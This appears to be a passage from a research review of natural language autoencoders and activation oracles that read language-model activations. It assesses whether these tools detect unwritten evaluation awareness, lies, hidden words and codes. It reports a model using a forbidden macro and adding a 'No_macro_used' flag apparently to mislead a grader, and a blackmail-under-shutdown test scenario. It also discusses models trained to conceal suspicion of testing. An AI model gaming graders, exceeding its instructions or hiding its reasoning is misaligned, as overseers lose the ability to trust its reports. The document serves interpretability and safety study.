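| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at working that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The explanations did much worse on the problems that the models got wrong, which could best show whether a verbalizer reads a model's working or makes it up. A verbalizer that recovers the problem, guesses the answer and makes up the working would produce this pattern, since it's easier to invent working that leads to the right answer than to a particular wrong one. But the models may have guessed on the problems they got wrong, leaving no working to report.

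Some explanations contain numbers that are hard to explain as text recovered from the input. Gemma was asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5) and answered 2. The NLA's explanation included the slope formula and the fraction 14/7, which isn't in the problem but results from subtracting the coordinates. The explanation didn't restate the two points, and the NLAs generally restated problems badly. The researchers take this as a sign that such values may be in the activation, though they add that an NLA might recover more of a problem than it writes down.

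The best example of an explained mistake is weaker than it looks. The problem asked for the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The NLA described a search for the smallest "pseudoprime" and mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number that passes a common test for primes. This fits the mistake, since 561 is the smallest Carmichael number. However, Claude Opus easily guessed the same mistake without the explanation. When Gemma had to invent explanations from the problem and the wrong answer, 3 out of 10 mentioned Carmichael numbers. Across Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only this explanation and one other were reasonably convincing accounts of the error.

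The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, which showed much clearer signs of text inversion. Given activations from the words of the problem, the oracle reliably wrote good solutions that reached the right answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was apparently solving the problem itself and presenting the solution as Qwen's reasoning.

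They then withheld those activations from the oracle. Qwen filled its reasoning section with a string of x's before answering, and the oracle read only the activations from that string. The oracle sometimes described a different problem. In one case, 128 students had to be split into teams of at most eight. Qwen correctly answered 16 teams, but the oracle explained how to divide 32 people into groups of eight and got 4. An oracle that recovered a garbled version of the problem and solved it itself would make this kind of mistake.

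These tests may also have looked for calculations at too early a layer. In a rough check with little data, probes could predict the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer. At the layer the NLA reads, about two-thirds of the way through the model, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. When the NLA failed to single out the answer, the model may not have computed it by that layer.

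### A suspicion of being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which makes the test a poor guide to its ordinary behavior. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives an example where this measure is misleading. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

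*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models, and each model's best probe separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. The models wrote about being tested much less than this might suggest. But the two kinds of prompt also differ in their wording, so the probes may be detecting that difference rather than a suspicion of being tested.

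Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one of Anthropic's safety tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to shut it down and that Kyle was having an affair. Opus chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Opus may well have thought so, but many people who read the scenario would think so too, so the explanation could reflect the scenario's text rather than Opus's thoughts.

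In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The model's output didn't mention a grader, but an experienced programmer would probably have reached the same conclusion from reading the script.

### Fifty chances to mention a test

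To measure suspicion across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model graded the NLA's explanation at each token, and they counted the transcript as evaluation-aware if the grader marked any of the 50 explanations that way. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

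They applied the measure to Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), which they took as a rough noise level.

That noise level is uncertain, since 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A result slightly above 5% therefore means little. Counting any one of 50 explanations also magnifies small differences. If each explanation has a probability $p$ of containing a stray remark about evaluations, and the explanations are independent, the share of flagged transcripts is

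$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

This is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1% and about 39% when $p$ is 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing conditions. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the grader counted explanations that identify where the text came from. These included "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known set of software problems, and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a set of difficult science questions. An NLA that recovered the gist of a question could recognize the source from its own training, even if the target had not. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can also respond to a text's topic.

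However, the measure doesn't simply pick up nearby words. On the blackmail test, Opus wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA reported it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the explanations didn't mention it. A verbalizer that was good at either recovering the surrounding text or reading the model's state should have mentioned it there.

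### Would a text reader have moved the same way?

Nobody can observe directly whether Opus believed it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker, and checked whether the NLA measure changed too. It moved in the expected direction in all three experiments. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of NLAs, accepts these experiments as corroboration. The results support the claim that the measure tracks something related to testing, but a method that reads only the input text might track it too.

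In the first experiment, the measure was higher on test transcripts than on real use, as it would be for any reader who knows what benchmarks look like. The researchers made the two groups harder to tell apart by including real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards, which look more like alignment tests. This makes it less likely that the measure was responding only to alarming subject matter, but it doesn't remove other clues, such as answer options labeled A to D or a conveniently placed secret about an engineer.

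The model rarely wrote that it suspected a test, which rules out the NLA simply repeating the model's own remarks. But the NLA could still have been picking up on clues in the prompt. The missing control is a text-only baseline that reads the same transcripts and judges whether each one looks like a test.

In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. One original began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and ended with four labeled options. In the new version, a user says hello, explains that they have just made a compound in the lab, and asks which of four candidates fits the data. The measure was equal or lower on all eleven rewritten tests, though several differences were small enough to be noise. A separate copy of Claude compared the original and rewritten prompts and often judged the new ones more realistic, so a reader of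 the text alone would have shifted in the same direction.

Steering comes closer to separating the model's internal state from the text, because it doesn't change the prompt. The researchers computed a vector from the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations on a matched prompt. While Opus answered the questions in six tests, they added or subtracted this vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the length of a typical mid-layer activation. Adding the vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six tests, including those where Opus never wrote about being tested.

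Someone who read only the prompts couldn't have predicted this. But the 50 tokens come from the response, and Opus wrote its responses under steering, so steering could have changed their wording too. In older transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6, stronger steering away from evaluation awareness reduced the NLA measure on three tests, but it also reduced the written suspicion. On tests with no written suspicion, steering could still change a response in subtler ways, such as by making it more formal or more careful.

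The interpretation also depends on whether the steering was still on when the researchers collected the activations. If it was off, the difference could have reached the NLA only through the words of the response. If it was on, the NLA might have detected the added vector itself, as the oracle may have detected "pirate".

Two further runs would help separate these effects. In the first, the steered model would process a response it wrote without steering, so only its internal state would change. In the second, the unsteered model would process a response written under steering, so only the words would change. If the measure rose in the first run but not in the second, the wording of the response could not explain the rise.

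Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the simpler alternative of asking the model afterward whether the transcript came from a test. They prefer the NLA, partly because the model might lie and because the question could prompt it to combine clues that it hadn't combined while answering. They speculate that an NLA is less able to make such inferences, since it receives only one activation. That is plausible for clues spread across a long transcript, but a single activation can be enough to identify a familiar benchmark.

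### A model that marks its suspicions

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a label for each prompt, which the Opus study lacked. Its researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to keep using the symbol in its answers without mentioning the symbol, or any suspicion that it is being tested, in its reasoning.

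The symbol's frequency depends strongly on whether the model is told it is being tested. The symbol appeared in 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests, and in 94% when the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. When the system prompt stated that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on all 14 datasets in the steering comparison. On tool-use tasks, however, the symbol remained rare even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so its absence doesn't prove that the model didn't notice the evaluation.

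The activation oracle had trained on the original Qwen, so it didn't know what § meant. It read a single activation from just before the model began to reason, and had to say whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers compared it with the original Qwen, given the same activation and question without any oracle training. These are the AUCs for predicting whether § would appear:

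| Prompts | Original Qwen | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests with added signs of a test (EvalAwareBench) | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Harmful tasks with placeholders that hint at a test (Triggers) | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The oracle's median was 0.63, which overstates its performance because it is the best result from 18 combinations of layer and wording. The original Qwen, also scored on its best combination, reached 0.58. Other methods did only slightly better than the oracle at the same position. The best probe had a median of 0.66, and the best version of a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to write had 0.72.

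The oracle's score of 0.72 on the reasoning puzzles is especially unimpressive because the first word of every prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol on its own with an AUC of 0.97.

Much of this label is predictable from the text. The trained model used § 72% of the time on questions that the original Qwen had said, in its reasoning, looked like a test, and 17% of the time on other questions. A high score would therefore not have shown whether the oracle was reading the model's suspicion or judging the prompt. The low score suggests that it did neither well.

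This doesn't contradict the positive results for NLAs, because the paper didn't test an NLA and its oracle had one activation, whereas the Opus measure had 50 chances. But the only test here with a label for each prompt gives little evidence that verbalizers can detect an unwritten suspicion.

The same model could support a better test. Its researchers also steered it toward evaluation by adding vectors at layers 8 to 28 of its 64, which raised the rate of § on real conversations from 15% to 38%. An oracle could read layer 48 of the steered model, twenty layers after the last added vector, before the model had written anything. The text would be identical with and without steering, and whether the model later wrote § would show whether its behavior had changed.

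## Does a good reconstruction rule out a text reader?

Most of the tests so far required someone to know, or at least guess, what the target model was representing. NLAs also come with a test that needs no such knowledge. The reconstructor receives only the verbalizer's text and tries to rebuild the original activation from it. The closer it gets, the more information about the activation the text must contain. But a copy of the prompt could also earn a high score, so a high score doesn't show that the text describes the model's state.

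### What the score measures

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the vector the reconstructor builds from the text $z$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Their NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error is 20% to 40% of what always outputting the average would give.

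Descriptions of the text are enough to reconstruct a good part of the activation. After the warm start, in which the verbalizer learns only to imitate Claude's descriptions of text snippets, the FVE is typically already 0.3 to 0.4.

A verbalizer that copied the whole prompt could probably score far higher, because the reconstructor could recompute the activation from the original words. Bazzani and Mossing list verbatim repetition among the degenerate solutions of the training objective. A verbalizer could therefore get an excellent score without reporting anything the model had worked out.

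Explanations are limited to 500 tokens, so they can't copy the longer training contexts in full, though some do quote sentences from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, within this limit, describing the model's processing may help the reconstructor more than quoting does. They accept that enough further training could still make copying dominant.

Even within the limit, a verbalizer could quote the last few words and summarize the rest, and a short prompt would fit into an explanation several times over. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites Audrey Anurin's analysis of released NLAs, which found that they act largely as summarizers. Explanations written for one model still worked with another model's reconstructor, although the swap lost about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the score therefore doesn't depend on anything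 specific to the target model.

Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve NLA training runs for 500 iterations each. The NLAs improved on every test in the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible technique behind an unwritten calculation. For most of the training, they kept getting better at naming a model's secret word and at mentioning an injected concept, neither of which a reader could find in the text. So longer training didn't simply turn the NLAs into text readers, but a rising reconstruction score was a poor guide to whether they were becoming more useful.

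Comparing models also suggests that better reconstruction need not mean more informative explanations. Of the three NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best on four of their five tests of how informative the explanations were. Differences between the target models make this hard to interpret, and the researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests.

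### An NLA that swaps France and Portugal

Denamganaï gives a short proof that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from an NLA's text.

We can build a second NLA from one that works well. Its verbalizer writes what the first verbalizer would, but swaps "France" and "Portugal" wherever they occur. Its reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. When the first verbalizer writes that the model associates Alice with France, the second writes that it associates her with Portugal, and both reconstructors rebuild the activation from the same sentence.

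The same trick works for any rule $\sigma$ that turns every possible text into another text and never turns two texts into the same one. Because no two texts collide, an inverse rule $\sigma^{-1}$ can undo the change. The new verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ instead of $z$, and the new reconstructor applies $\sigma^{-1}$ first, so for every activation

$$\mathrm{AR}(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

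The two NLAs rebuild exactly the same vectors, so any score that depends only on the original and rebuilt vectors is the same for both (Proposition 3.8).

Proposition 3.9 describes what happens to a reader. Let $J_M$ be how well a reader $M$ can tell true accounts from false ones with the help of the verbalizer's text. Then

$$J_M(\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(\mathrm{AV})$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the original verbalizer. On the left, an ordinary reader takes the relabelled text at face value. On the right, a reader receives the original text but applies the relabelling before interpreting it. Both end up with the same words in front of them, so they make the same choices and get the same score. The second NLA is therefore exactly as useful to an ordinary auditor as the first would be to someone who thought "France" meant Portugal. An auditor's success depends on giving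 the words the meanings that the NLA gives them, and the reconstruction score contains no information about that.

The proof shows that such an NLA could exist, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. The warm start and the penalty on drift keep NLAs close to ordinary English, and among the NLAs that people train, those with better reconstruction may well be more useful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But these tests would not detect a code that consistently swaps one meaning for another, because paraphrasing "Alice is Portuguese" doesn't change her stated nationality.

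A separately trained reconstructor is a better check because it did not learn the private meanings shared by the verbalizer and its original reconstructor. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used artificial stories and marketplaces whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

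Denamganaï found much less of this in two released NLAs. Gemma's reconstructor used Qwen's explanations at least as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's own reconstructor did have an advantage over Qwen's in one version of the test, but not when the explanations were paraphrased. These NLAs seem to write mostly in plain English, so a private code is probably not the main reason to distrust them.

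### False descriptions with nearly the same score

An NLA can also reconstruct well while writing plain English that is almost entirely untrue. Denamganaï describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used deliberately implausible descriptions. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with the usual warm start. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the other NLA's claims.

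Even 7.6% is very low. Reinforcement learning improved the usual version's reconstruction but made its claims less plausible, lowering the figure from 21% to 7.6%. The other NLA's claims became slightly more plausible, with the figure rising from 0.08% to 0.7%.

The false descriptions may have produced this result because they nearly always quoted the snippet's final words correctly and often stayed close to its theme. Another NLA, whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token, reached 0.67. So for this model, a score near 0.7 may require little more than the last few words and a rough idea of the topic, both of which come from the input text.

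The experiment used a small model and fairly few documents, and larger NLAs make more true claims. But it shows that a good FVE can't rule out even a bad text reader.

### The right conversation but the wrong details

Denamganaï then measured what a reader could learn from the explanations. He used 96 real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then made up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each. For example, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one.

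A second language model read either the transcript or the NLA's explanation and tried to pick the true account. In an easier version, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. The results for Qwen are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing:

| What the judge read | True account against accounts of other conversations | True account against close rivals | Close rivals, with evidence from another conversation |
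|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |
| NLA explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |

The last column serves as a baseline because the judge can sometimes spot an edited account by its style. The judge closed 99.7% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score when given the transcript, and 12% when given the explanation. For Gemma, the judge closed 26% with the explanation. With an activation oracle's answer to "Describe this text" instead of the explanation, the judge closed 19%.

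The transcript contains the answers to all of these questions, so a perfect text inverter would have done as well as the judge who read the transcript. These NLAs are clearly not perfect text inverters, and they are not reporting details of the conversation by some other means either. The results are consistent with a verbalizer that recovers the gist and guesses the specifics.

Some of the detail may have been missing from the activations themselves. Each activation came from a single token near the end of a conversation, and a linear probe applied directly to it closed only 17% of the distance. This doesn't make the NLA a better monitoring tool, but it means we can't attribute the whole loss to the verbalizer.

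The gap between the two kinds of question shows why matching an explanation to its activation is an easy test. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that explanations matched the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good".

### Identifying without explaining

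Šekrst and Geld turn this gap into a general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine an explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The list of words helps the reconstructor find the right vector, but the part about softening bad news may add nothing. If it does add something, the verbalizer's score depends on where the phrase moves the reconstruction, not on whether the phrase is true. A claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only by as much as the new words made the reconstruction worse.

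The objection is incomplete, because reconstruction can reward a report of the model's state. Suppose that two activations come from almost the same text and differ because the model is softening bad news in one case and hiding it in the other. The reconstructor could distinguish them only if the verbalizer reported the difference, so training would reward an accurate report.

But that reward can be small. If the difference accounts for 0.1% of the variance in activations, reporting it correctly raises the FVE by only about 0.001. Describing the topic and the last few words raises it far more and leaves less room to report the difference. About 95% of the training text for Anthropic's NLAs also resembled ordinary pretraining documents, which probably include few cases where a model suspects a test or hides a motive. This may be why Sood found that a true sentence about a user's influence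 helped a reconstructor no more than a false one.

### Changing one claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, because an average score over whole explanations could hide claims that matter a great deal. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was too noisy to verify individual claims. False claims related to the text also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones. This makes sense because the system rewards closeness, and naming the wrong Korean king still conveys that the text concerns Korean history. All of these claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't show whether the reconstructor can detect false claims about the model's thoughts.

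Dingeto changed claims instead of deleting them. If $z'$ is the explanation with one claim replaced by a false alternative, the effect of the change is

$$\Delta = r(z) - r(z')$$

where $r$ is a reconstruction score that equals 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. Explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 before any changes. Across 1,517 specific claims, the change lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of them, and by more than 0.02 for 4.2%. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, while masking their content words ruined the reconstruction. The score seems to depend on the overall gist, with most of the specific claims along for the ride.

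These percentages are lower bounds because the method isn't very sensitive. A related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes were also about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the gist, so many of the specifics were probably not available in that activation.

Even if changing a claim does lower the score, the target may not have represented what the claim says. Suppose that an explanation describes Alice as French, and changing this to "Portuguese" makes the reconstruction worse. The reconstructor evidently uses the word "French", but it might use it only as a clue that the prompt mentioned Lyon. The word would be just as useful for that if the target did not represent Alice's nationality at all. Dingeto's codes are a more extreme case, since the reconstructor depended on wording that was false.

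Dingeto proposes checking the verbalizer's claims against a simple probe instead of the reconstructor. The method first trains the target model so that the probe can read chosen facts from its activations. On Pythia-160M, a small model, this check separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. However, it works only for facts chosen in advance, and an auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

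### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an edited explanation could change what the target model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit".

They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers used the difference to steer Opus at the line break:

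$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta h}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}, \qquad \Delta h = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

When the steering strength $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

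This is mostly evidence about the reconstructor, which can turn a change in English into a vector that Opus treats in roughly the intended way. It is also some evidence about Opus, because changing its activation at the line break changed a word it wrote much later, as we would expect if it plans its rhymes there. But a vector half as long as the activation is a large change. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text, Opus didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement did work on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

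The experiment provides much less evidence about the verbalizer. A verbalizer could have recovered the line from the activation and guessed "rabbit", as any reader would, from the carrot and the need for a rhyme with "grab it". The edited explanation would have been identical, and the steering would have worked just as well, because the added vector doesn't depend on how the verbalizer arrived at "rabbit".

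The researchers recognized that a vector containing "mouse" might simply make Opus more likely to write "mouse". Their second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a reward function that favored even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always answered with an even number, though without the system prompt it always gave an odd one. The NLA's explanations said that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it kept answering with numbers.

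Here the edit doesn't name the new answer, so Opus must have used the changed information to choose a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which Opus responded to the vector as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers carry a penalty. On that reading, the vector affected the choice, but it may have done so by changing a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers instead of a belief.

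The word "penalty" might also have made Opus more careful to do what the user asked. An edit saying that odd numbers carry a penalty would help test this, in a version of the prompt where Opus gives odd and even answers about equally often. Opus should then give more even numbers if it uses the content of the edit, and more odd numbers if the word just makes it more obedient. The setup is fragile, though, since small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behavior through the public version of the model.

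The reward function was also in the prompt, so a verbalizer could have written that even numbers earned a reward by recovering the prompt's words, without reading anything Opus had inferred from them.

Šekrst and Geld suggest routinely checking claims with edits like these. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, an auditor should treat the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. This would filter out claims that have no effect, but the couplet shows how a claim could pass even if the verbalizer didn't read it from the model's state.

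A useful control would be to write a false explanation of the same activation, for example one in which Opus plans to end the line with "dog", and then change "dog" to "mouse". If the resulting vector produced "mouse" as often as the original edit did, the original edit's success would not be evidence that the verbalizer was right about the rabbit.

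## Which tests can expose a verbalizer that simulates a human?

Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that training a system to report what another system knows doesn't guarantee true reports, even if people know the right answer to every training example. Their argument applies to verbalizers.

### A diamond in a vault

In one thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond. A predictor uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People approve the plan if the predicted video looks good. But a plan could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. The predictor must represent the trick in some form, or it couldn't have predicted the video. So people add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the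 pedestal?"

The reporter trains on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Even if every label is right, at least two reporters get a perfect score. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what is there. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person watching would believe, and reports that. Both give the same answer in every scene a person can judge, so they have the same training loss. They differ only when a trick is too subtle for people to notice, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

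Wrong labels make things worse, because the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets rewarded for it, while the direct translator gets penalized.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable. In training, an evaluator rewards the answer it considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, unless something in the method favors one successful system over another.

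Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Correct labels on simple code fit two rules equally well: "this code works" and "the engineer would think this code works". The rules give different labels only for code with bugs that the engineer would miss.

We can't infer from these results how often real training produces a human simulator. The first theorem covers only systems that are optimal under every change in conditions, and no verbalizer is close to optimal in this sense. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, so they reject a training method if it fails in a single plausible scenario.

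### Whose answers do verbalizers learn to give?

In verbalizer training, the evaluator is usually a language model that has read the text. In LatentQA's pirate example, the target model may have adopted the accent without representing a goal of sailing the Seven Seas, but training still rewarded the verbalizer for repeating o1-preview's answer. Such an error is easy to learn, which is the condition in the first theorem.

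The classification tasks for activation oracles have more reliable labels, but those labels also come from the text. Predicting neighboring tokens doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but it trains the verbalizer to recover what a human would see, which is the first step in simulating a human. Bauer and colleagues' questions about the target's later reasoning are harder for a human simulator, but one that was good at guessing how the reasoning would continue could often answer them.

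Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complicated reporters, since a human simulator, unlike a direct translator, has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. They objected that translation also becomes complicated when the predictor is large enough. A more immediate problem for verbalizers is that they start as language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they already have a good model of what people would say. This is true even of Patchscopes and SelfIE, which need no further training.

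### Four verbalizers that don't report the state

Suppose again that the prompt says Alice grew up in Lyon, the target learned from an invented biography that she is Portuguese, and the verbalizer learned from another that she is Norwegian. A verbalizer could fail to report the target's belief in four ways:

- A **nearby-word reader** recovers a few words around the activation, such as "writing to her sister", and guesses a country.
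- A **prompt reader** recovers the whole sentence and answers "France".
- A **memory reporter** answers "Norway" whatever the activation contains.
- A **deferential reader** finds Portugal in the activation but also recovers "Lyon", and answers "France" because a person who read the sentence would.

The prompt reader behaves like the human simulator in the vault. The deferential reader is harder to catch because it ignores the state only when the text would lead a person to an answer, and then it gives that answer. If we asked it for Alice's favorite color, which the sentence doesn't hint at, it would report whatever the target represents. Training could produce such a verbalizer if the labels always matched the person's answer when the text suggested one, and if reading the state helped on all other questions.

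A test exposes one of these verbalizers if its result would differ from that of a verbalizer that reported the target's state accurately. The table assumes that the target represents the fact in question and that the verbalizer has not learned that fact separately.

| Test | Nearby-word reader | Prompt reader | Memory reporter | Deferential reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again without activations | No | No | Yes | No |
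| Compare with a text-only baseline on questions the text settles | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Same nearby words, different earlier text | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same prompt, different hidden words | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same text, different injected concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| A belief that a reader wouldn't expect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same visible behavior, different known causes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
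| Reconstruction score | No | No | Yes | No |

Without activations, only the memory reporter can still give its answer. The others lose their evidence, but so would an accurate verbalizer.

When the text settles a question, an accurate verbalizer, the prompt reader and the deferential reader would all do about as well as a good text-only baseline, so we can't use a tie to tell them apart. The nearby-word reader does worse when the clue is further away, and the memory reporter does worse when its memory contradicts the text.

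When the earlier text changes but the nearby words stay the same, the nearby-word reader and the memory reporter don't change their answers. The prompt reader changes its answer to follow the earlier text. The deferential reader does too, because a person who read both versions would also change their mind.

In the hidden-word test, a verbalizer that answers from the prompt or from its own memory cannot distinguish between the models. The results in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore rule out the first three verbalizers as the main source of the answers. In a similar check, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that most secret words appeared considerably more often in explanations of the model that hid them than in explanations of other models. But the deferential reader would pass, because the prompt gives a person no reason to expect "moon" or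 any other word, so there is no human conclusion for it to defer to.

Injected concepts work the same way for the first three verbalizers. For the deferential reader, the result depends on the question. If a researcher injects "volcanoes" while the target reads about tax law and then asks what is on the model's mind, a person wouldn't rule out volcanoes, so a deferential reader might mention them. If the prompt states that the injected concept is "tax", a person would answer "tax", and so would the deferential reader.

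Testing a verbalizer on a belief that a reader wouldn't expect exposes all four, but if the verbalizer fails, the test doesn't show which one is responsible. In the shuffled version of PersonaQA, Li and colleagues' verbalizer nearly always named the country that suited the person's name instead of the one the target model had learned. It would do this whether it was guessing from the name, remembering such names, or deferring to what a reader would expect.

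One test uses runs that look alike to a person but have different causes, such as a denial that is a lie from one model and true from another. A person would judge both denials the same way, so a verbalizer that simulates a person must get one of them wrong. The test works only if nothing in the text reveals the cause.

The reconstruction score exposes the memory reporter because its text is unrelated to the activation. The nearby-word reader can score well by quoting the last few words and naming a likely topic. The deferential reader describes almost everything correctly, and overriding one fact lowers its score very little.

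### Where a person would be wrong

A hidden word leaves a human reader uninformed. To catch deference, the text must mislead the reader, and the experimenter must know the truth.

The pirate experiment meets these conditions at low steering strengths, where the oracle detected a change that a text reader missed. When asked "Is the model behaving strangely?", a deferential reader should have agreed with the text reader. However, the oracle was trained on pirate examples, which may have made the vector so easy to recognize that it overrode everything else.

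The results on lying are more worrying. The oracle's probabilities separated lies from honest denials, but it often judged the lies truthful. A deferential reader would do much the same, because information about the lie would affect its probabilities but it would still give a trusting person's verdict. Poor calibration would also explain the result.

Tests can separate these explanations by including cases where an honest model appears to be lying. For example, a model might give a false answer that it believes, in a conversation that makes a lie seem likely. A verbalizer that simulates a human reader would call the answer a lie, while one with a fixed tendency to answer "truthful" would not.

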